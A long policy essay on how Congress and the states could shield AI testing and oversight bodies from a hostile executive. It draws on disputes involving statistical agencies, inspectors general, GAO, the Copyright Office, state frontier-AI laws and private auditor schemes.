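The Energy Information Administration collects data on energy production and demand and makes forecasts. It is part of the Department of Energy, whose secretary may prefer optimistic forecasts. Under the U.S. Code's *Energy Information Administration* section, which dates from 1977, the agency's head does not need approval from anyone else in the department to collect or analyze information. The head also does not need "the approval of any other officer or employee of the United States" for the substance of statistical or forecasting reports before publishing them. The publishing rule is broader because it also covers White House staff, though perhaps not the president.

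The clause removes a veto, but it helps only a head who wants to publish. Congress therefore added duties, such as publishing the results of a monthly survey of demand for renewable fuels. Another provision of the U.S. Code requires the agency to release documentation with its reports, which makes it harder to quietly change a method to get a more welcome number. These provisions do not protect the head's job, because the law sets no fixed term and does not limit the grounds for dismissal.

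A bill for the testing center could copy the clause almost word for word. It should name evaluations of AI models, because a test of whether a model can break into a network may not count as a "statistical or forecasting" report. H.R. 9363 would already let the director publish test results, and the clause would add that the director needs no one else's approval. A president might object that everyone in the executive branch must follow instructions, including those about publishing. *Slaughter* did not decide that question, and the clause is easier to defend than for-cause protection because the president could still dismiss the director.

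Officials can also weaken a report by commenting on a draft. *Under Trump, government watchdogs losing their independence* (Rein and Kornfield, 2026) describes an audit of the Social Security Administration's phone service that its inspector general published in December 2025. The audit found that the wait to speak to someone had fallen to under ten minutes. A draft had also included total wait time, a less flattering measure, which averaged from 46 minutes to over two hours that year. That measure disappeared from the draft after the agency reviewed it. There may have been a technical reason, but neither the agency nor the inspector general's office gave the reporters one.

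The Education Department's Office of Inspector General followed a safer procedure in its *Review of U.S. Department of Education Changes in Staffing and Operations* (2026). It printed the department's objections in full, answered them and left its findings unchanged. A statute could require an AI testing body to handle comments from developers and officials the same way.

### Release dates and the Bureau of Labor Statistics

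A fixed release date makes it obvious when a report is missing. The US government's rules on releasing statistics grew out of a 1971 dispute in which Labor Secretary James Hodgson twice described the jobs figures more favorably than the Bureau of Labor Statistics had, and then canceled the bureau's press briefings. The American Prospect recounts that a congressional investigation followed and eventually led to a White House budget office directive. According to Fortune (2026), budget office policy forbids executive officials to release or discuss market-moving statistics before publication, or to comment publicly until at least 30 minutes afterwards.

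On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth for July and large downward revisions for the two months before. President Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and called the numbers "rigged", according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. He offered no evidence. Presidents receive a confidential briefing before each release, so Trump may well have known the figures in advance. The bureau's release rules still got the report out on time, but they didn't protect McEntarfer from dismissal.

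They may also have helped to protect later reports. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) found no evidence of manipulated data in the year after the dismissal, and the bureau reported job losses in some months. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a critic of the bureau, to replace McEntarfer, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans opposed it. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career economist at the bureau, on August 7, 2026, hours after the bureau published its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal.

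The bureau's career staff probably deserve much of the credit. Matsumoto told senators that he would be its only political appointee and that career staff would approve any change of method. A young testing center has fewer settled methods, so a new director could change how it tests with less resistance.

Scheduled release dates did not prevent a leak or a gap in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' data. In January 2026 Trump posted figures from a jobs report the evening before its release and told reporters, "When people give me things, I post them." Erica Groshen, a former commissioner of the bureau, told Newsday that early disclosure can bring fines or jail, but that past offenders had usually faced little punishment. The bureau never published an unemployment rate for October 2025 because a government shutdown had stopped data collection.

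AI testing isn't done on a monthly schedule like the jobs report, but Congress could tie publication to an event that the testers' superiors don't control, such as by requiring a report within 60 days of a model's public release. The deadline should be in the statute, since the budget office can rewrite its own directive.

Congress can also require an office to report to it directly. Another provision of the U.S. Code requires the energy agency's head to be available to testify on request. Inspectors general report to Congress every six months, but each report goes first to the department's head, who has 30 days to send it to Congress and 60 more to publish it. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that Homeland Security's report for April to September 2025 took nine months to reach the public, about five months longer than the law allows. Shutdowns caused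 part of that delay. An AI body could avoid the rest by sending its reports to Congress and its department on the same day.

### When a test result would help an attacker

The best argument against automatic publication is that some AI test results are dangerous. If testers found a way to make a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, a full report would teach others how to get the same explanation. Even a ranking of models can help an attacker choose one. The danger lasts longest with models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot fix copies that people already have. Developers may also stop volunteering their models for testing if they expect the press to report the weaknesses.

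However, officials who can keep results secret can also hide embarrassing ones. In 2025 Homeland Security's inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, sent undercover investigators through airport checkpoints with simulated weapons and explosives. The investigators questioned whether screening machines could detect threats in shoes, which a popular new policy let passengers keep on. The department classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited it to 13 people chosen by Secretary Kristi Noem, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. Keeping such a weakness from the public makes sense, but the list also left out the leaders of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints and had to fix the problem.

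A statute can delay publication instead of forbidding it. Computer security researchers often give a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. Congress could give AI developers the same period and let the president extend it once by giving Congress written reasons. If nobody can repair the flaw, as with a downloadable model, delay achieves little, and the testers should permanently withhold the method of exploiting it.

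The public could still get a summary that names the model, describes the ability tested and states whether the safeguards held. The testing center's July 2026 report on Kimi K3 gave this kind of information. The testers should write the summary themselves. Security officials could remove particular passages, but only if they state a reason for each. Otherwise, a hostile executive could redact the finding along with the dangerous technical details.

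The full details could go to Congress in a classified annex. Members could not repeat them in public, but they could question officials in closed session and change the law. Noem's list for the airport finding included only three members of Congress. A statute should therefore name the committees that receive the annex. It should also include the senior member from each party, because a chair from the president's party may prefer not to ask.

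### Refusals at Homeland Security and Education

An oversight body that is free to publish still needs access to the facts. Inspectors general have a legal right to all of their department's records, with two exceptions. Congress can pass a law that expressly limits their access, and at Homeland Security the secretary can block inquiries into certain sensitive matters. The secretary must then explain the decision in writing, and the inspector general must tell the president and Congress.

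On March 2, 2026, Cuffari told Congress in a letter that no secretary had ever sent him such a notice, yet the letter listed 11 denials of access. Senator Gary Peters attached it to a letter of his own. Trump had kept Cuffari in the job in 2025, so the complaint is hard to dismiss as partisan.

In November 2025, the department cut off Cuffari's auditors from an immigration enforcement database they had used for about ten years. For some other databases, it offered extracts instead of direct access, and the auditors could not check whether the extracts were complete. In a criminal investigation, the department set conditions that Cuffari said would reveal details to people who might be connected to the case. Its intelligence office also refused to take a routine step that Cuffari needed to see another agency's secret files. The refusal delayed a review, begun after the 2024 attempt to assassinate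 Trump, of how the Secret Service handles intelligence about threats.

Noem denied blocking Cuffari and said he needed to provide details about his requests. A department has reasons to limit standing access to databases of personal or counterintelligence information. But the law does not make access depend on whether the department finds a request convincing, and auditors who must explain every search may alert the people they are investigating. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, said he would obstruct Senate business until the department answered his questions about its oversight, according to Government Executive's *Homeland Security Department is stonewalling watchdog investigations, GOP senator alleges* (2026).

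Education Department officials did much of the damage to oversight by delaying the inspector general's work. René Rocque, the acting inspector general whom Trump removed in June 2025, had planned to start reporting on the department's job cuts that summer. In a May letter to House committees (Education Department OIG, 2025), she wrote that the department had refused to hand over most of the documents she requested because they were "deliberative" or involved in litigation. It had also canceled interviews and insisted that one of its lawyers attend any new ones. Rocque answered that privilege was no reason to withhold documents from her office, because the office is part of the department. The dispute was still unresolved the following February, according to the Education Department OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress, No. 91* (2026).

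The report on the cuts came out on June 22, 2026, almost 15 months after the period it covers. FedScoop reported that the auditors had used Microsoft Office and Teams to work out who had lost their jobs. They found that at least 1,579 of 3,902 employees had gone, but could not establish why the department had ended particular contracts and grants or what major work its offices were still doing. The department blamed court orders for the missing information. The auditors replied that it had never explained how giving them access would violate those orders.

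GAO had similar trouble when it examined what the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting group, had done inside six agencies' computer systems. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the auditors could not establish the full extent of DOGE's access or whether it had followed security rules. Two of the agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate.

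In each case officials could refuse with few consequences for themselves. A statute for an AI body could give an agency 15 days to hand over records. An agency that missed the deadline would have to send Congress its reasons, and the body could ask a court to order access. The body should also list in each report what it asked for and did not get, as the Education auditors did.

### What an AI tester needs to see

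An AI testing body depends on information from companies as well as from the government. It needs access to models before their release, including versions with the safeguards switched off, so that it can test what someone who defeated the safeguards could do.

| What the tester needs | Who can cut it off | What a statute could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | The developer, or the official who controls the government's side of a voluntary agreement | A duty on developers to submit models |
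| Developers' records, such as internal test results and incident logs | The developer | A power to demand documents |
| Classified data, such as intelligence on how attackers use AI | The agency that owns the data, or the office that clears the tester's staff | A right of access and a deadline for clearances |

The US center relies on voluntary agreements with developers. These are quick to sign, and a company that expects no penalty may share more than a law would require and lend its engineers. But the company can end its agreement after a bad report, so the center has a reason to be lenient with the companies it most needs. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can fine a developer that refuses access.

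Since *Slaughter*, the leaders of an American testing body with such a power would probably lose any protection from removal without cause. If an ordinary executive agency held the power instead, a hostile executive could keep the testers idle by demanding nothing. A fixed duty would leave less to the executive's choice. For example, the statute could require developers to submit every model above a certain level of computing power 30 days before release, although someone would still have to enforce that requirement.

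A legal right to demand models would help an oversight body mainly against developers. It may achieve no more against a hostile executive than Cuffari's right to the databases did.

### Job protection, pay and hiring

Most established federal employees can challenge a dismissal, and the agency must then justify it on grounds of poor work or misconduct. A new job class, Schedule Policy/Career, would remove that protection from up to 50,000 people in "policy-related" posts. The administration finalized the rules early in 2026, according to Government Executive's *Federal oversight faces ‘structural conflict’ as political appointees enter IG offices* (2026). Critics expect the change to replace career staff with political appointees, while officials say they will not dismiss anyone over political affiliation. An elected government can fairly expect its policy staff to carry out its program,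 and the old rules made it slow to remove those who would not.

That claim is much weaker for staff who measure things. Groshen told Mutikani that government statisticians "do not have a policy-influencing job", although their numbers affect policy. She feared the administration would ignore the difference. The testing center's staff may be more exposed than the statisticians, because they also write guidance for developers and oppose foreign rules. Congress could exempt any post whose main work is testing or analysis.

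Low pay can keep a testing body small even if nobody is dismissed. Ordinary federal salaries could not exceed $195,200 in 2025, and leading AI developers pay experienced researchers several times as much. Special pay rules help, but H.R. 9363 would let the center hire only 15 technical experts under them. If those experts served fixed terms, a hostile director could shrink the staff by not renewing their appointments.

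Control over hiring can have the same effect. During the hiring freeze that lasted most of 2025, acting inspectors general had to ask the heads of the agencies they monitored for permission to fill exempted posts, according to Rein and Kornfield. The government's personnel office says it later gave that role to a committee of inspectors general. An AI body's statute could let its director hire up to a set number of people without the department's permission.

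### How many staff the inspectors general lost

Published estimates of the losses in inspector general offices range from 10 to 19 percent, largely because they cover different dates and offices.

| Decline | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| About 12% | All inspector general staff, from personnel data | 2024 to 2026 |
| 16.6% | All inspector general staff, from personnel data | January 2025 to early 2026 |
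| 10% | Average cabinet department office, from budget documents | The administration's first year |
| 19% | Average cabinet department office, from personnel data | December 2024 to May 2026 |

The 12 percent figure comes from Pasternak and the 16.6 percent figure from Rein and Kornfield. Their different starting dates probably don't fully explain the gap. If both analyses ended at the same headcount, the offices would have had to grow by more than 5 percent between Pasternak's starting point and January 2025, so the analyses may also have counted different offices. Rein and Kornfield also give a 12 percent figure, but for the rest of the civil service. FedScoop reports a loss of nearly 1,500 people since 2024.

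Whether the inspectors general look singled out depends on which count of their staff is used. According to GAO, the workforce of 22 major agencies fell by more than 11 percent between December 2024 and January 2026. The inspectors' offices shrank about as fast as the rest of the government by Pasternak's count, but noticeably faster by Rein and Kornfield's.

The cabinet averages give a small office as much weight as a large one. The increase from Piper's 10 percent to the Partnership's 19 percent is also partly due to a change of method. Budget documents usually average staffing over a year, so they are slow to reflect recent departures, and about 65 percent of the 2025 departures from the 22 agencies came in the second half of the year.

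The staff losses appear to have reduced investigations more than other work. The Partnership for Public Service found that the offices with the deepest staff cuts, at Treasury, Education and Housing, also had the steepest falls in investigative reports. Treasury's office lost 31 percent of its staff and issued 55 percent fewer of these reports. According to the Partnership, shrinking offices give up investigations first because they are mostly optional. An AI testing body that lost staff would probably keep the tests its statute required and drop the others, so Congress should require the tests that a hostile executive would most want dropped.

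## Oversight bodies in Congress and in the states

The inspectors general lost leaders, money and staff because the president had authority over them or over the departments that housed them. Congress and the states can run oversight bodies outside the president's authority. Congress already uses one such body to audit federal AI work, and California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models. The administration challenged both congressional and state oversight in 2025 and 2026.

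### The Government Accountability Office

GAO, Congress's auditor, has about 3,000 employees. The president nominates its head, the comptroller general, subject to Senate confirmation. The term is 15 years and the law forbids reappointment, according to govinfo's *Title 31*, so the holder has no reason to please anyone to win a second term.

The statute gives the president no power to dismiss the comptroller general. Congress can do so by impeachment or, after a hearing, by joint resolution, but it never has. OpenJurist's *31 USC 703* lists the grounds for a joint resolution as permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, and a felony or conduct involving moral turpitude. Because the president can veto a joint resolution, removal by this route requires either the president's agreement or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

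GAO's funding is also fairly safe from the White House. Legislative agencies apportion their own appropriations, so OMB could not close GAO the way it closed the council of inspectors general. When DOGE asked to place a team inside GAO in May 2025, GAO refused because it is part of the legislative branch.

A more serious threat came in mid-2025, when House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget from $812 million to about $415 million. GAO was then examining dozens of cases of withheld money. Congress kept the budget at $812 million that November because the House could not make the cut without the Senate.

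The comptroller general, Gene Dodaro, finished his term at the end of 2025, and the post has had no permanent holder since. The president could not install an acting head because the law lets the comptroller general designate an employee to take over, and Orice Williams Brown took over. Nine months into the vacancy, GAO could still issue findings the president disliked. In September 2026, under Brown, it found that President Trump had broken the law by canceling $810 million in spending without Congress's approval (Krawzak, 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*).

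Russell Vought, the White House budget director, responded that GAO had become "hyper partisan". The administration also argues that GAO's opinions do not bind the executive, because it is part of the legislative branch. That argument makes GAO's findings easier to ignore, but also makes it harder for a president to claim that GAO's head is an executive officer whom the president may dismiss.

### Why Congress's own office cannot enforce the law

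In 1985 Congress set yearly limits on the federal deficit. If the deficit was going to exceed a limit, the comptroller general would calculate how much to cut from each program, and the president had to order those cuts. A member of Congress and a union of federal employees sued, and the Supreme Court struck the arrangement down by seven votes to two in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986).

The majority reasoned that Congress may not carry out the laws it passes, so it cannot give that job to someone it can dismiss. Doing so would "reserve in Congress control of the execution of the laws", in the words of Justia's summary. It made no difference that comptrollers general had acted independently in practice.

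Justice White called this control an illusion because Congress needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote to remove the officer. Justice Blackmun would have struck down Congress's old removal power, which it had never used, and kept the officer's new budget duties. White described more accurately how the law worked in practice, but the majority's rule still stands.

After *Slaughter*, Blackmun's solution would not help an AI regulator either. If Congress gave up its power to dismiss the regulator's head, the head would be an executive officer whom the president could dismiss at will. Congress therefore cannot create a body that licenses AI models and is safe from both branches.

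A congressional office can still test models that developers volunteer, audit how agencies use AI, and publish what it finds. In *Slaughter* the Court accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work, so such an office is probably the legally safest place for AI testers whom a president dislikes. The drafters should not give the office power to sue. GAO has the power to sue over withheld money, but it has used that power only once, in 1975, and the power is doubtful because the Court has since classed lawsuits to enforce the law as an executive function.

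### Choosing the next comptroller general

Since 1980 the law has provided for a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties to recommend to the president at least three candidates for comptroller general. Krawzak (2026), in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*, describes how this worked on three earlier occasions. In 1981 the commission agreed on eight names, and Ronald Reagan picked one. In the 1990s and in 2010 the commission's members could not agree, so each party sent its own list. Bill Clinton chose David Walker, who was on both parties' lists and on Clinton's own.

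In November 2026 Republican leaders skipped the commission. On November 16 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy for management at OMB, to run GAO. A Senate committee held a hearing three days later and approved him 8–7 along party lines on December 1 (Litman, 2026). Democrats are due to take control of the House, and very probably the Senate, in January. *Trump's pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress* (Heckman, 2026) reports that Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has promised a "bipartisan process" for the post if Democrats have the majority.

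Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the committee, defended the shortcut by saying that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and could have sent a list. But his staff gave some Democratic offices less than a day to send one. A better argument would have been that the commission is slow. In the 1990s and again after 2008, the country waited more than two years for a confirmed comptroller general. The law also sets out the commission's duties but does not clearly require the president to choose from its list.

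According to Heckman and Newhouse's *‘I’m not here as a plant.’* (2026), Ueland told senators that he was not "a plant" and had hardly discussed his interest in the job with Vought. He knows the budget process well and spent years as a senior Senate aide. But he would have to judge whether OMB had illegally withheld money while he was one of its leaders. His assurances persuaded John Curtis, a Republican senator who had worried that the choice was too partisan, according to Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’* (2026).

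Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, was not persuaded and kept Ueland out of a group of nominees whom the Senate planned to confirm in one vote (Heckman, *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee*, 2026). Political Wire's *Thom Tillis Confirms He'll Keep Blocking Nominee* (2026) quotes a HuffPost report that he objected to how the White House had bypassed Congress, not to Ueland himself. On December 4 he again refused to speed up the nomination, according to Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (2026). A majority could still confirm Ueland in a separate vote before the new Congress begins.

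If it does, the 15-year term will protect Ueland as firmly as it protected Dodaro. He would serve until late 2041, through four presidential elections, and a Congress that distrusted him would need a two-thirds vote in both houses or a willing president to remove him. A term that long helps whoever wins the first appointment. For an AI office, a term of six or seven years would limit the damage from one bad choice and still outlast a presidential term.

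### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to explain scientific questions to its members. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its board and appointed the director. The office produced about 750 studies, on subjects from nuclear war to genetic testing, before Congress closed it.

After Republicans won both houses in 1994, they promised to shrink government and started with Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment cost about $22 million a year. Its critics said its reports often took too long to influence a vote, and that universities and other agencies could do the same work. Some conservatives also remembered a 1984 paper from the office that had cast doubt on whether President Reagan's planned missile defense would work. Several Republicans, including Amo Houghton of New York, fought to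 save the office, but Congress provided money only to wind it down, and it closed in September 1995.

The office's balanced board made its reports more credible to both parties, but the board did not control appropriations. President Clinton did not oppose the office, but he could do little for it except veto Congress's whole budget for itself. An office in Congress therefore faces the risk of a hostile majority there instead of a hostile president. Assembling a majority is harder than issuing an order alone, and a majority acts in public. But a party that has just won both houses can close a small office within a year.

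Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it. No Congress has done so in 31 years, although a science and technology team at GAO has taken over some of its work. GAO was much harder to cut in 2025 than OTA had been, probably because members of both parties rely on its audits for many purposes. This suggests placing AI testers inside GAO instead of in a small new office, though their work would then also depend on who becomes comptroller general.

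### The Library of Congress and the Copyright Office

The Library of Congress is also formally part of the legislative branch, but the president appoints its head, the librarian, with the Senate's consent. The librarian appoints the register of copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office. On May 8, 2025, Trump dismissed the librarian, Carla Hayden. The next day, the Copyright Office released a draft report in which it doubted that AI developers could always train models on copyrighted work without permission. On May 10, the White House told the register, Shira Perlmutter, that she had lost her job.

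*Who Runs Congress's Agencies?*, from First Branch Forecast, a newsletter on Congress, attributes Perlmutter's dismissal to the report, which had irritated the White House's allies in the technology industry. The timing fits, but Trump had dismissed Hayden before the report came out, so he may have wanted control of the whole library. If the newsletter is right, Perlmutter lost her job over an unwelcome finding about AI, a risk the head of an AI testing office would also face.

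Trump named Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, as acting librarian. Perlmutter sued, arguing that Blanche did not lawfully hold that post and so could not dismiss her. An appeals court let her keep working during the case. On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court refused to suspend that order but said it was not ruling on the merits (Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job*, 2026). The administration has since asked the appeals court again to let it remove her while the case continues (Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*). The courts have not yet settled whether a president may dismiss officials inside the library.

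The government's argument is respectable because the Copyright Office registers copyrights and helps write binding rules, which is executive work. The D.C. Circuit held in 2012 that the Library of Congress acts as part of the executive branch when it does such work. A drafter who wants Congress to protect an AI office should therefore not let the office write rules or grant permits, and should keep the president out of the appointment.

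Under the *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act*, which the House passed in June 2026, the senior members of two committees would recommend three candidates for Librarian of Congress, and the Speaker, the Senate majority leader and the two minority leaders would choose one by majority vote. The same four could dismiss the librarian at any time. Each party would normally have two of the four votes, so neither could appoint or dismiss a librarian alone. If the four deadlocked over a new librarian, a deputy appointed by the previous one would take over.

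The bill would treat the Copyright Office differently by having the president appoint its register directly. Joe Mullin, in *Congress Just Rushed Through A Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul* (2026), objects that this would make an influential office much more political. The bill also does not cover the comptroller general, a gap that First Branch Forecast's *Big Changes for the Library of Congress and Government Publishing Office* pointed out well before the Ueland nomination. LegiScan's *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act* page still showed the House-passed text as the latest version in September, so the Senate had apparently not acted.

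### The offices in California and New York

A president cannot give orders to state officials. Since 1997 the Supreme Court has held that the federal government may not make them carry out federal programs either. This gives a state AI office a constitutional protection that no federal office has.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies mainly to companies that develop the most advanced AI models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and warn the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

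New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and creates an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the office will publish a yearly report. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law makes developers hand over a model for the state to test, so both states depend on what companies find and report. (Illinois has a frontier safety law too, which involves private auditors.)

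Governors have considerable control over these offices. The director of California's emergency office and New York's financial superintendent serve at their governor's pleasure. California's law allows the emergency office to share incident reports with the legislature but does not require it to, so a hostile governor could have the office withhold a worrying report. Governors can also block or weaken a bill before it becomes law. In 2024, Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill that would have created a board for frontier models, and Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought New York's law closer to California's before she signed it.

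The attorneys general are a real check on this because voters in both states elect them separately from the governor, who cannot dismiss them. They would still need to hear about a violation, so a state could require developers to send each incident report to the attorney general as well as the governor's office. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so California's arrangement will soon have to work under a governor who did not sign the law.

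### How the federal government can stop the states

Congress can preempt, or override, state law by statute, but it has found this difficult to do for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. Republican leaders were promoting similar language again by November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but it did not become law.

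Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which had the attorney general set up a task force solely to fight them in court. States whose AI rules count as "onerous" also lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

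An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. One likely argument is that a state burdens interstate commerce when it regulates models that people use everywhere. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on how farmers in other states raise pigs. States could also challenge the funding condition, since Congress created the broadband program without tying the money to AI laws. But a lawsuit takes time, and a state legislature may prefer to drop its law to keep the money.

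Colorado changed its law under pressure. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement based on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC said the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, because Colorado had already postponed the act and the governor had doubts about it from the start.

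The Federal Trade Commission added a third form of pressure in July, when its two remaining members proposed a policy statement that federal law overrides rules like Colorado's wherever they conflict. EPIC answered that the commission has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement does not bind courts, but it can embolden companies to resist a state.

### The three-year preemption proposal

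The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for a period of three years, but states could still have regulated how people use the models. The office of Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two lead sponsors, wrote in an explanatory document that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce the new federal standards.

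There is a good case for one national rule. A dangerous model does not stay in one state, developers would otherwise have to follow several sets of reporting rules, and a voter in Ohio has no say over California's legislature. But Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption of state laws a "generational mistake" because it would turn today's minimum into a maximum while the technology is changing fast.

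The draft would also have made AI oversight easier to disable. It would have relied on a federal center whose director had no protection from dismissal. If a president had silenced that center, the states could not have passed substitute rules for developers until the three years ended. The attorneys general could still have sued, but the offices in Sacramento and New York might have lost the incident reports they rely on.

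The proposal has since become narrower. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what the California and New York laws require. On November 19 Trahan published a new summary calling for "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal act and override weaker ones. The bill has not passed, and the debate moves to a Democratic House in January.

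If Congress lets a federal agency decide which state laws are "more protective", a hostile president could have the agency rule against California. The act should leave that decision to the courts and keep each state law in force until a judge rules.

### Congress and the states compared

| | An office in Congress | A state office |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Can investigate, test volunteered models and publish. Cannot license, fine or order anything. | Can require reports, fine developers and write binding rules, unless Congress preempts them. |
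| Expertise | GAO has a large staff and a science team, but mostly audits agencies. | Small and new. The host agencies know disasters and banking better than AI. |
| Classified material | Some. GAO has cleared staff, but intelligence agencies often resist its requests. | Very little. State officials need federal clearances, which a federal agency can refuse. |
| A single hostile leader | No president can close it. A hostile majority in Congress can, and a hostile comptroller general could weaken it from inside for years. | No president can close it. A governor can replace its head, but not the attorney general. |

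A congressional body and a state body would respond differently if a president stopped the federal testing center from publishing. GAO, which works for Congress, could investigate the order and, if the executive gave it the records, tell Congress what the center had found. It has little recourse when the executive refuses. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed its lawsuit for the records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force, and GAO did not appeal.

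California would not need the executive's cooperation, because its information comes directly from the developers. It could continue to collect incident reports and sue companies that hid them. But it would learn nothing from the classified cyberattack tests that Executive Order 14409 assigned to other federal agencies, and it could not run its own tests unless a developer agreed or the model was freely available.

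A state could fix part of this by hiring testers and requiring developers to give them access to models. California, with a budget of more than $300 billion, could easily afford a laboratory the size of the federal center. Staffing it would be harder, since the state would compete with AI developers for the same people. Several states could share one laboratory, which would also keep it running if a single governor withdrew.

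## Private auditors as a layer of oversight

A state that cannot hire enough AI testers can make developers hire outside auditors, as Illinois decided to do in July 2026. The auditors work for private firms or nonprofits, so no president or governor can dismiss them or leave their posts vacant. Under the more formal proposals, a government would license or accredit these firms and nonprofits as independent verification organizations, which check developers' safety claims or practices.

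### Measuring outside government, deciding inside it

Most versions of the proposal divide the work in the same way:

1. A legislature or agency sets safety standards and accredits auditors who can test against them.
2. An accredited auditor examines a developer's models, records and safety procedures.
3. The auditor reports to the government and publishes its findings, or at least a summary.
4. The government decides whether to fine the developer, restrict a model or do nothing. The auditor cannot compel anyone.

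Supporters of private auditing used to argue mainly that auditors could pay experts more than the civil service does and change their methods faster than an agency can write rules. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, adds the political argument that, after *Slaughter*, anyone who wants some distance between an AI regulator and the president has to look partly outside government. A president could influence an auditor when its license came up for renewal, but could not direct its daily work or dismiss its head.

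This argument should also appeal to people who want stricter oversight. If a few developers dominate the industry, a president may be tempted to go easy on a favored one in return for political support. An auditor with a long license would have less reason to go along with this. Wilf-Townsend does not want auditors to be fully independent, because the public needs some control over such an important industry. He also concedes that a badly built system of private auditors could be worse than a well-designed public agency.

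In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Freedman argues that Congress should separate the technical work of measuring models from the political decision about how much risk to accept. He would have the federal testing center set measurement methods, private testers compete to apply them, and elected officials decide on fines and halts. If Congress, the states and the public can all read the same findings, no single office can suppress a bad result. Freedman has a stake in the idea because he heads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organizations.

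His separation is useful, but his design has the private testers report to the testing center. If their findings reached the public only through the center, an instruction like the June pause on the center's own reports could hold those findings back. The testers would therefore need the right to publish their findings themselves.

### What Illinois, Connecticut and Virginia passed

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026. From 2028, developers of the most advanced models with yearly revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). As in California, each developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied and whether its internal controls work. The auditor does not have to test a model, although DLA Piper's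 *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes these as audits of AI models. A developer could therefore pass by following a vague plan of its own.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state senate, has the developer choose and pay its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have access to experts in the safety of advanced models, but the audit rules do not require any agency to accredit it. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, though it can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes.

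The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may first remove trade secrets and anything that could endanger security, and should explain the redactions. The copy it sends to the state's emergency agency and attorney general is also redacted. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalties match New York's.

No federal official takes part in this process, which is its main strength against a hostile president. A developer may follow federal rules instead, but only if the state's emergency agency finds that those rules require audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. Congress could still override the state law by statute.

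Connecticut's program is closer to what Freedman has in mind, but it is small and voluntary. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verification organizations, and developers can ask them to verify a model. In return, if the model injures someone and the victim sues, the developer can use the verification as evidence, but it can't do so against the attorney general or a state agency.

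Each organization that applies must propose its own definition of an acceptable level of risk and a way to measure it. Freedman says elected officials should make that kind of choice. The state can reject a proposal, but it will be judging standards that private applicants wrote.

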